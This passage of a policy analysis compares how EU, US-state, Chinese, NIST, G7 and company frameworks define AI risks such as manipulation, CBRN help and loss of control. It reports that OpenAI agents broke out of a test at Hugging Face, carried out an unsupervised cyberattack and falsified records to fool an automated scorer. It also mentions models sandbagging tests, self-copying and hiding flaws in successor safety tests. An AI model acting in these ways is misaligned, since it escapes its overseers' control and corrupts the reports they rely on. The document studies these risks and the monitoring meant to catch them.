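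The act is much less help with the fake nurses, because its duties for platforms generally don't extend to private messages.

Article 50 of the AI Act sets rules for labelling AI-generated content, and a separate code of practice, finished in 2026, explains how to follow them. According to National Law Review, companies that provide systems for generating content must mark the output so that software can detect it. Signatories to the code do this with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, though one layer of marking is enough for plain text that can't carry metadata. Those who use the systems must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

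Honest publishers will follow these rules, but the group in the example won't. Labels may also do little to weaken the persuasion. The Straits Times reports that participants in the election experiments knew beforehand they would be talking to an AI, and some still changed their minds. People have a right to know who they are talking to, so labels are worth having, but they are a poor defence against a convincing false story.

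Two jobs fall to the model provider because nobody else is well placed to do them. Before release, the provider has to find out how well the model manipulates people and add safeguards if the risk is too high. After release, if the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can look for customers who hold thousands of conversations from the same script, even across several messaging services. The provider could also build marking into the model, which the labelling code encourages but does not require.

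### Whether it takes an advanced model

Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the 2025 experiments cast doubt on whether harmful manipulation meets that condition. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models and estimated that ten times as much computing power increases persuasion by only 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the main training run.

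The researchers also paired an open model small enough to run on a laptop with a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. Anyone with the right data could do the same, whatever safeguards the frontier companies adopt.

Scale is a better argument for calling the risk specific to frontier models. At 14 minutes each, 200,000 conversations would take about 47,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly 300 people. A government could hire them, but a small group probably couldn't. A capable AI agent might set up the accounts, remember what each voter had said and change its approach if the first one failed. None of these experiments tested that, because the researchers supplied the participants and the model only had to talk to them.

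On this evidence, signatories would learn more from testing whether a model can run a campaign than from measuring whether it is one point more persuasive than the previous model.

### What a provider can measure before release

The leading companies disagree about whether to track this risk. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from the categories in its framework, while Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its own. Signatories to the code must track manipulation, using measurable risk tiers that include at least one the model has not reached.

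*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests models for this risk. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India either read biased information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model always had a hidden goal. With some participants, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and with others they told it not to deceive anyone.

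In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed people's minds and got them to sign petitions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. A provider therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting its manipulative replies.

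The study shows that a provider can measure some of this risk before release, though the company was testing its own product. Such tests have three limits. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to see whether a model can, so they have to rely on small stakes. They also can't wait ten months to see which effects last. Results don't transfer well between countries either. Those from India differed significantly from those from the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the three countries is in the EU, so signatories should run tests in several EU languages before relying on such results.

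Setting the tiers is also difficult. Frontier models are already more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, so they have passed one obvious threshold. The next tier could be the ability to plan and run a campaign with little human help, which a provider could test with simulated voters.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason, for example through false urgency or misleading information. They consider manipulation a harm in itself, even when it fails. The code's definition of manipulation names the means as well as the harmful outcomes, and gives weight to influence that people can't detect, so their view that it defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes is only partly right.

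Their distinction works well for a model that frightens people into a decision, but less well for what models do best, which is to produce many relevant claims quickly. This looks like rational persuasion, but nobody can check 37 claims, the models' average in the expert comparison, during a 14-minute chat. Rand points out that even accurate claims can mislead by omission.

Influence can be strong without being manipulative. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a nonpartisan AI voter guide that made people more likely to say they would vote. A definition of manipulation that covered this guide would also cover most civic education.

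It is better to ask whether the model has an aim that it hides from the person, and whether the person would object if they knew. In a Yale study that Asharq Al-Awsat describes, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of the conversations in which users explained their political views and then asked for a recommendation. That is not manipulative if the model is honestly matching candidates to the user's views. But if its developer had secretly trained it to favour one party, the same recommendation would be manipulation on a very large scale, and a tester might see nothing wrong in any single conversation. To detect it, testers would have to give the model many pairs of imaginary voters with equally strong views on opposite sides, and check whether one party gets more recommendations than those views justify.

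## How other laws and official reports draw their lists

The fake nurses in the election example fall under one of the EU's four compulsory risks, but California's law on frontier AI doesn't cover them. California's legislators used a different test for which risks to include. New evidence doesn't explain the difference, because the governor signed the law less than three months after the EU published its code.

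### One definition in three American states

California's act, SB 53, concerns "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things:

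- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. A developer of such a model must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk covers three risks and has no clause for "any other" risk, so a developer that has dealt with those three does not have to look for more.

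California's cyber clause is narrower than the EU's definition, which covers a model that helps a human hacker. California's requires the model to act without meaningful supervision. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people still chose the targets, and that was probably enough human intervention to put the campaign outside California's clause, regardless of the damage it did.

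California's text gives a baseline for deciding whether a model's help is significant, which the EU's definitions lack. It excludes information that is available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a competitor's chatbot.

The version of New York's RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page uses the same thresholds and the same three scenarios. It also states that a fall in share value doesn't count as loss of property. This exclusion matters because a large company's shares can lose $1 billion in value in a morning. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

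Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert. The version the state Senate passed in May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the definition of catastrophic risk and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

### Longer lists that bind nobody

A Chinese standards committee known as TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body, but the framework is guidance and not law. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes three groups of risk:

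- **inherent risks**, which come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms and insecure data;
- **application risks**, which come from how people use it;
- **derivative risks**, which are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, demand for energy and the amplification of bias.

Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) adds disinformation, help with committing crimes and possible weaponisation to the examples. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mentions deepfakes and, more speculatively, AI systems becoming self-aware.

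The framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, instead of setting a single test that a risk must pass. The grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, so a fairly simple model could receive a high grade if thousands of hospitals relied on it.

The US standards agency NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use such systems. A risk qualifies if generative AI creates it or makes it worse, which is a low threshold. The profile's twelve categories are CBRN information or capabilities; confabulation, meaning made-up facts; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenisation; human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system; information integrity; information security; intellectual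 property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and problems with components from other suppliers.

The profile's 2024 list may change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk management framework that the profile builds on. Doing the same to the profile would affect at least three of its twelve categories.

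The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It asks them to pay attention to seven kinds of risk when they test their systems: CBRN weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; health and safety; models that copy themselves or train other models; harm to individuals and communities, including bias and discrimination; threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation; and chain reactions from a single event.

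The G7 code has no threshold of harm, and developers decide how much attention each risk deserves.

### What "systemic" means in the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026. They reviewed evidence for governments and imposed no duties on anyone. They grouped risks by cause:

| Group | What causes the harm | Risks in the group |
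|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Somebody uses AI to do harm | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | AI fails or acts in ways nobody intended | Unreliable performance; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Many people and organisations come to use AI | Effects on jobs; risks to human autonomy |

The EU code always requires signatories to assess four "systemic risks". The report puts all four in its first two groups of risks. Its chapter on systemic risks covers two other risks instead.

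In the AI Act, "systemic" describes the size and reach of a risk and its link to advanced capabilities, whatever the cause. The report uses the word for harm that comes from AI's place in society. For example, if translation agencies across Europe replaced most of their staff with AI, thousands of people would lose their jobs even though no model had malfunctioned or been misused. That would be a systemic risk in the report's sense. Under the EU code, a provider would have to decide whether the effect was specific to high-impact capabilities and significant enough to include.

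### The lists side by side

In the table below, "compulsory" means every developer with full duties under the law or code must assess the risk. "Optional" means the document names the risk but either lets the developer decide whether to assess it or imposes no duties at all. "Absent" means the risk has no entry of its own.

| List | Cyber offence | CBRN risks | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Discrimination |
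|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU first draft, 2024 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| EU final code, 2025 | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, within loss of control | Compulsory | Optional |
| California, New York and Illinois | Compulsory if the model acts unsupervised | Compulsory, for weapons | Compulsory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
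| China's Framework 2.0 | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional, mainly as disinformation | Optional |
| NIST profile, 2024 | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent | Optional, as information integrity | Optional |
| G7 code, 2023 | Optional | Optional | Optional, as self-copying | Optional, as training other models | Optional, as disinformation | Optional |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Optional | Optional; biological and chemical only | Optional | Absent | Optional | Absent |

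The lists that developers must follow are the shortest. The state laws have three scenarios and the final EU code has four specified risks, compared with seven in the G7 code and twelve in NIST's profile. One likely reason is that adding a category to a law gives every covered company more work and exposes it to penalties, while adding one to guidance only makes the document a few pages longer. In New York, these penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A short legal list therefore doesn't show that its drafters thought the missing risks were unimportant.

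### Help with a biological weapon

Every list covers a model that guides a science graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, but the wording differs. The EU code describes such a model as "significantly lowering the barriers" for an attacker. The G7 code also refers to lower barriers, and NIST's first category is CBRN information or capabilities. The International AI Safety Report places biological weapons under malicious use.

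China Daily (2025) reports that the Chinese framework warns of "the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This could confuse a reader who knows the EU term "loss of control", because the Chinese phrase refers to control over the knowledge, and the model itself may be working as its developer intended.

The American test is the hardest to meet, because the help must be "expert-level" and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. If a model gives a thousand novices help that a good student could give, it may make an attack more likely without meeting the first condition. The nerve gas attack in Tokyo would meet the second condition only because it injured so many people. The EU code has neither requirement, so a provider would have to assess both cases.

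### An agent acting outside its permitted scope

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts as loss of control under the EU code. OpenAI's agents also evaded their developer's control in the American sense, and their unsupervised cyberattack fits the second scenario. But the damage was far below $1 billion, so under the state laws the break-in is evidence of a catastrophic risk that a developer should assess, rather than a catastrophe itself.

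California's SB 53 handles prototypes that a company never plans to release better than the EU's AI Act, which it is doubtful covers them at all. SB 53 applies to a frontier model from the start of training. It requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state a summary of these assessments, normally every three months.

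Its reporting rules, however, would probably not have covered the break-in. A developer must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents falsified some records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The case for reporting the event is stronger under the EU's rules on serious incidents, provided that the AI Act applies.

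The other lists vary more than their headings suggest. The International AI Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so the term does not fit here because OpenAI regained control. The Chinese framework includes a principle of ultimate human control, which the agents clearly breached. The G7 code mentions self-copying, which the agents are not known to have done, but its entry on offensive cyber capabilities fits. NIST's profile would cover the hacking under information security but has no category for the loss of direction that led to it.

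### A personalised election campaign

The campaign with the fake nurses fits the EU's definition of harmful manipulation if it reaches enough people. It would also have come under persuasion and manipulation in the first draft. The relevant terms elsewhere are "information integrity" in NIST's profile, disinformation as a threat to democratic values in the G7 code, and "influence and manipulation" in the International AI Safety Report.

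The state laws don't cover manipulating voters, because nobody is physically hurt and a vote isn't property. An unsupervised model that raised money through false stories might be committing theft by false pretence, but the laws would cover this only if it took more than $1 billion in a single incident. American legislators may also have avoided the subject because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech.

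China's framework and the EU's both name disinformation, but their aims differ. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Chinese Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on risks from information content. China has no competitive national elections, and a rule against disinformation there can protect the party from its critics as well as the public from lies.

### A biased model that many lenders use

Suppose 40 lenders use the same model to score loan applications, and it wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants from an ethnic minority. If the lenders made their mistakes independently, an applicant who tried three of them would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all three. With a shared model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 1 in 10.

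The first draft of the EU code covered the harm that can arise when many lenders rely on one model as large-scale discrimination. Under the final code, the provider decides whether it is a systemic risk. NIST's category fits best, because "homogenisation" describes what goes wrong in this case. The G7 code lists bias and discrimination, and the Chinese framework includes bias both as a technical flaw and as something AI can amplify across society.

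The loan-scoring case fails every part of the American test. A rejected application isn't property damage, thousands of separate decisions aren't a single incident, and scoring loans isn't one of the three scenarios. The current edition of the International AI Safety Report has no heading for the case either, although the first edition, in January 2025, listed bias among the malfunctions.

Leaving the discrimination off these lists doesn't make it legal. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most other state laws and proposals on AI focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Lenders must also obey ordinary anti-discrimination law, but a bank that sees only its own decisions may not discover that 39 others are making the same mistake.

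### Why the tests give different answers

The EU's test is based on where a risk comes from, while the American test is based on how bad the result could be. This difference will matter more as small models improve. Once they can help with a weapon, the risk will fit Article 3(65) less well, but in California it will stay on the list for every frontier model. The weakness of California's law is that it doesn't cover dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The legislators acknowledged that such models may pose catastrophic risks in future and might need another law.

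SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability, so a developer still has plenty of room to decide that a risk doesn't count. For example, two developers may agree that an attack would kill 500 people but disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is "material".

Named scenarios are easier to enforce than open types of harm. A regulator can check whether a company has tested its model for help with weapons, but can't easily prove that the company should have thought of an unlisted danger. However, a new kind of risk stays outside the law until legislators add it. If a chatbot seriously harmed the mental health of 5,000 people a year, the state laws wouldn't require any developer to assess this as a catastrophic risk, while the EU code requires signatories to consider it. The EU's combination of four fixed risks and an open search for others is the better design,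 provided that the AI Office checks how companies carry out the search.

The limit to single incidents is harder to defend. Like the per-incident threshold in OpenAI's EU framework, it ignores the total harm, so ten attacks that each kill 40 people don't count but one that kills 51 does. Legislators had a practical reason for it, since investigators can usually trace one event to one model more easily than a slow rise in harm. That reason is much weaker for the ten attacks, because they could be traced one by one. Adding up related incidents would cover those attacks without turning the law into a general rule on social harm. The loans would still need a different test, and China's grading by scale of use is closer to what is needed.

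### Agreement and borrowing

Weapons and cyberattacks appear on every list in the table, and loss of control on nearly all of them. The texts show a good deal of copying, so this agreement is weaker support for the choice of these three risks than it would be if nine groups of experts had studied the evidence separately.

The three state laws amount to one judgement, because Illinois and New York followed California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that California's governor called his state's act a blueprint for others, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as a model for the Illinois act. An earlier New York bill, available on the State Senate site, defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls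 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments replaced this test with California's revenue test and brought the act into line with California's.

Even the introductory findings match California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) declares that New York "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", as California's legislators had declared of California.

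The EU list also shares origins with other lists. Recital 110 of the AI Act reproduces most of the G7 list, including the chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The EU code's drafters also consulted major international reports when they chose their risks. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and helped write the code's safety chapter, so where the two documents match, they partly reflect the same person's view.

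The report seems to have influenced the American laws as well. SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", the report's names for its first two groups. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the RAISE Act's sponsor quotes an expert warning about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and society losing control, in wording that matches the report's first edition. The same three concerns appear earlier in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on the day the G7 published its code. The order defined the most worrying models as those that might help with CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

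China's list is the least likely to be a copy, since it has its own structure and covers subjects the American laws leave out, such as jobs. But it isn't fully independent. China Daily quotes Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as saying that the new version was "further aligning with international norms". Lists can also share a heading before there is agreement on what it means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of "loss of control" of AI in the Chinese literature.

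The nine documents therefore represent perhaps three or four partly separate judgements. Copying lets a company run one set of tests for several governments, and lets states reuse a good definition. But it also spreads mistakes, which may include the limit to single incidents that three states now use.

Agreement among governments adds little to the case for the three shared risks, which rests mainly on direct evidence such as AISI's tests of hacking and the July break-in. The state laws' omission of discrimination is also weak evidence against including it in the EU list. Those legislators set out to regulate sudden catastrophes, a category that excludes discrimination however much harm it does.

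## How AI companies draw and revise their lists

AI companies were listing dangerous capabilities before legislators adopted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU AI Act, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. Anthropic published its first list in September 2023. A framework names the capabilities a company tests for and sets out what it will do if a model has them. Companies wrote the early frameworks voluntarily and chose what to include. Companies that have signed the EU code must now assess its four specified risks, even if their own lists omit them.

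### The categories side by side

OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, is its own policy. It divides risks into Tracked Categories, where OpenAI must add safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold, and Research Categories, which might cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in the EU and California.

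The table's Anthropic entry comes from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. The other entries come from the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their lists since.

| Framework | Cyber offence | CBRN risks | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tracked | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | AI self-improvement tracked; autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards under research | Removed |
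| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers, for biological and chemical threats | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Named, but without tiers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Two thresholds, chemical and biological only | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Included | Included | Automated AI research; misalignment, as exploratory | Included |
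| Meta, July 2025 | Included | Chemical and biological only | Not a main category | Not a main category |
| xAI, August 2025 | Included, as a dual-use capability | Biological and chemical | Included | Only as a tendency to deceive users |

All five companies cover biological and chemical weapons, but nuclear and radiological weapons get less attention. OpenAI gives secrecy and physical barriers as its reasons.

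Companies use several names for loss of control, and matching them to the code takes some judgement. AI self-improvement and automated research correspond to only some of the code's eight factors. Anthropic's category for misaligned AI is closer to the code's main concern, because it covers models that could sabotage the work people rely on them to do.

None of these lists has a category for discrimination. The Future of Life Institute also looked for frameworks from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but found none published. Its comparison doesn't cover Mistral, which has signed the code and so needs a framework if any of its models carries systemic risk.

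### OpenAI's criteria and the removal of persuasion

The April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework was the first since OpenAI introduced it in December 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a risk now had to meet before OpenAI would track it:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
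- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to making that harm possible.
- **Severe:** the harm would mean thousands of deaths or enormous economic damage.
- **Novel:** the harm was not already achievable without advanced AI.
- **Immediate or irreversible:** the harm strikes at once, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI leaves a risk off its tracked list if it fails any one of the five criteria, even if it meets the other four. This is stricter than the EU code, where speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to count as systemic but aren't required. Meta's criteria are similar to OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta models a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. Discrimination would probably fail both companies' criteria, because it is an old problem and usually builds up slowly.

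OpenAI requires tracked risks to be measurable, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for is left off the list, even though it may be just as serious as one with a good benchmark. The Research Categories partly solve this problem by listing such dangers while OpenAI develops tests for them. According to OpenAI, these categories include long-range autonomy, deliberately doing badly in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards.

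OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and didn't make it a research category either. It said it would instead handle persuasion through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, including influence operations, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

Persuasion meets some of the five criteria more clearly than others. Researchers can measure it, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed, and a path to harm is easy to describe. Its severity is more doubtful, since a stolen election doesn't kill thousands of people by itself, although it might lead to a war that does. Governments ran influence campaigns long before AI, so AI mainly adds the ability to hold thousands of personal conversations at once. The effects on opinion mostly fade within months, but by then they may have changed an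 election result that stands for years.

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI justifies treating manipulation differently by arguing that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, since a laboratory test can't show who will run an influence campaign.

But monitoring starts only once people have the model, and a company needs to know how persuasive the model is to decide how much monitoring it needs. The Model Spec doesn't measure persuasiveness either. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect it. Rules about how a model should behave don't determine when it is too dangerous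 to release.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to replication and the evasion of safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks and warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

### Google DeepMind's decision to add manipulation

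Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Google DeepMind attributes its choice of risks to "early research" into where future models were most likely to cause severe harm, but the Future of Life Institute found that the framework describes no formal method for choosing them. Its decision is therefore harder to check than OpenAI's, although the resulting list is closer to the code's.

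The final code made manipulation a compulsory risk category in July 2025, after Anthropic had decided to leave it out and before Google DeepMind added it. Both companies signed the code. This may have encouraged Google DeepMind to add the category, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Experts also knew much less about persuasion by AI models in 2025 than they do now. Anthropic had consulted experts and decided that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. That reason is weaker now that researchers have run experiments on tens of thousands of people.

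The two decisions seem to have affected later work. Google DeepMind later ran its manipulation studies, while OpenAI still called its own approach "exploratory" in May 2026. When a risk is in the framework, the company has to develop tests for it.

### Anthropic's five versions in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. It said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

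The Future of Life Institute's comparison used version 2.2, from May 2025, which put CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research first and described cyber operations as an emerging category still under evaluation. Version 3.4 differs in several ways:

- It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, and none for radiological or nuclear ones.
- It has a category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. An example would be a model that helps train its successor and hides a flaw in the successor's safety tests.
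- Its research category covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, although for now Anthropic's tests focus on AI research.
- Cyber operations have no threshold at all.

The missing cyber threshold is surprising, given how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated networks. One possible explanation is that Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and few cyberattacks would qualify. The omission doesn't mean Anthropic has stopped testing for cyber risk, but someone who read only this policy would get a poor idea of what the company's models can do.

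The changelog shows little about how the categories changed. It describes the later revisions in some detail, but the entry for the February rewrite, the largest change, is two sentences and a link to a blog post. The entries after February mention no new or deleted categories, so these differences probably date from the rewrite.

Listing a risk also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. In the first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level, as GovAI describes. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable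 model in some situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. The argument is reasonable, but the change means two companies can list the same category and have committed to very different actions when a model reaches it.

### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face break-in

On 18 August 2026, five weeks after the break-in, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes what had already changed:

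- OpenAI isolates risky work from the internet more strictly, so that one compromised service shouldn't be enough to let a model out.
- It monitors all tests with tools, and all training by trial and reward that uses them, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they should pause the activity.
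- It requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses.

All of these are rules for running and containing models, and OpenAI announced no new risk category with them. It promised an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but no new version appears among the October and early November posts on its *Safety* page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges the safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release.

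OpenAI's Preparedness Framework arguably already had the right category. It had listed undermining safeguards as a research category 15 months before the company's agents broke out of their test, but research categories have no threshold that triggers stronger protection. The framework did address misaligned models inside the company. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this but found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

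It is also unclear who will maintain the list. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its work to other groups. The Frontier Governance Framework names the head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. If the summary is right, someone else will have to take over that role.

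### Fitting company lists to the code

Signatories reconcile their own lists with the code in at least three ways. Google DeepMind takes the simplest approach and now includes manipulation in its main framework alongside the other risks.

OpenAI instead wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, explains that the Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages serious risks, while the new document builds on it and shows how the company's practices fit the code. OpenAI (2026) also called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" when it announced the new document in May.

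This works well for cyber offence, where the new document could reuse OpenAI's existing thresholds, but badly for manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the earlier document. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control, but gives manipulation one paragraph and no tiers. It says it currently estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks.

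The code requires tiers for all four, so OpenAI's published text falls short of what the company signed. The AI Office may have received a fuller version than this public summary, but OpenAI describes its approach as being in its "early stages", so it probably doesn't have finished tiers elsewhere. OpenAI's definition is also less explicit than the code's. It mentions influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but leaves out the code's reference to high-stakes decision-makers, which makes it easier to overlook a model that deceives one central banker.

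OpenAI's separate document also has to meet California's law. Its definition of loss of control starts with the EU's wording, then adds the state's clause about autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it. Combining the two definitions saves work and does no harm here, because the result is broader than either. The code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, but OpenAI names none.

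Anthropic also leaves its legal duties out of its main policy, and says it will use separate documents wherever regulations require more than the policy covers. So the policy's lack of a cyber or manipulation threshold is not evidence that Anthropic is breaking the code.

The third option is cross-referencing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, includes a key showing which passages come from the code or the AI Act, which come from California's law and which come from neither. The key lets a regulator quickly see which promises the law requires and which the company could withdraw at will. Adding one would improve any of the real frameworks with little effort.

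### Whether companies should control their own lists

Companies can test a model months before outsiders see it, and they can change their policies without a parliament's approval. For example, Anthropic's first policy came out a month before the G7 code mentioned self-copying, and it already had a threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. In 2026, the company issued five versions in less than five months, during which the EU's four specified risks stayed the same.

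Companies don't always set a firm rule for a danger they spot early, though. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it prompts more tests and faster preparation but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had concluded that the capability at that level didn't justify them. OpenAI took an early interest in models that undermine safeguards but didn't set a binding threshold for them either. Companies have been fastest at changing safeguards and the wording of thresholds, and slower to turn a new concern into a category with consequences.

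The opposing worry is that a company will drop a category once it becomes burdensome. Persuasion is the clearest case. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, and by 2026 frontier models were beating elite debaters in text conversations. If OpenAI had kept the category and set a threshold at the level of a human expert, its models might well have crossed it by now, which would have required the company to add safeguards or explain why it hadn't.

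That doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to save money. Companies have also taken on costs, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring and Google DeepMind's manipulation studies. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a public break-in, and Google DeepMind added its manipulation category after the code had made it compulsory. We therefore can't learn much from either case about what companies do without outside pressure.

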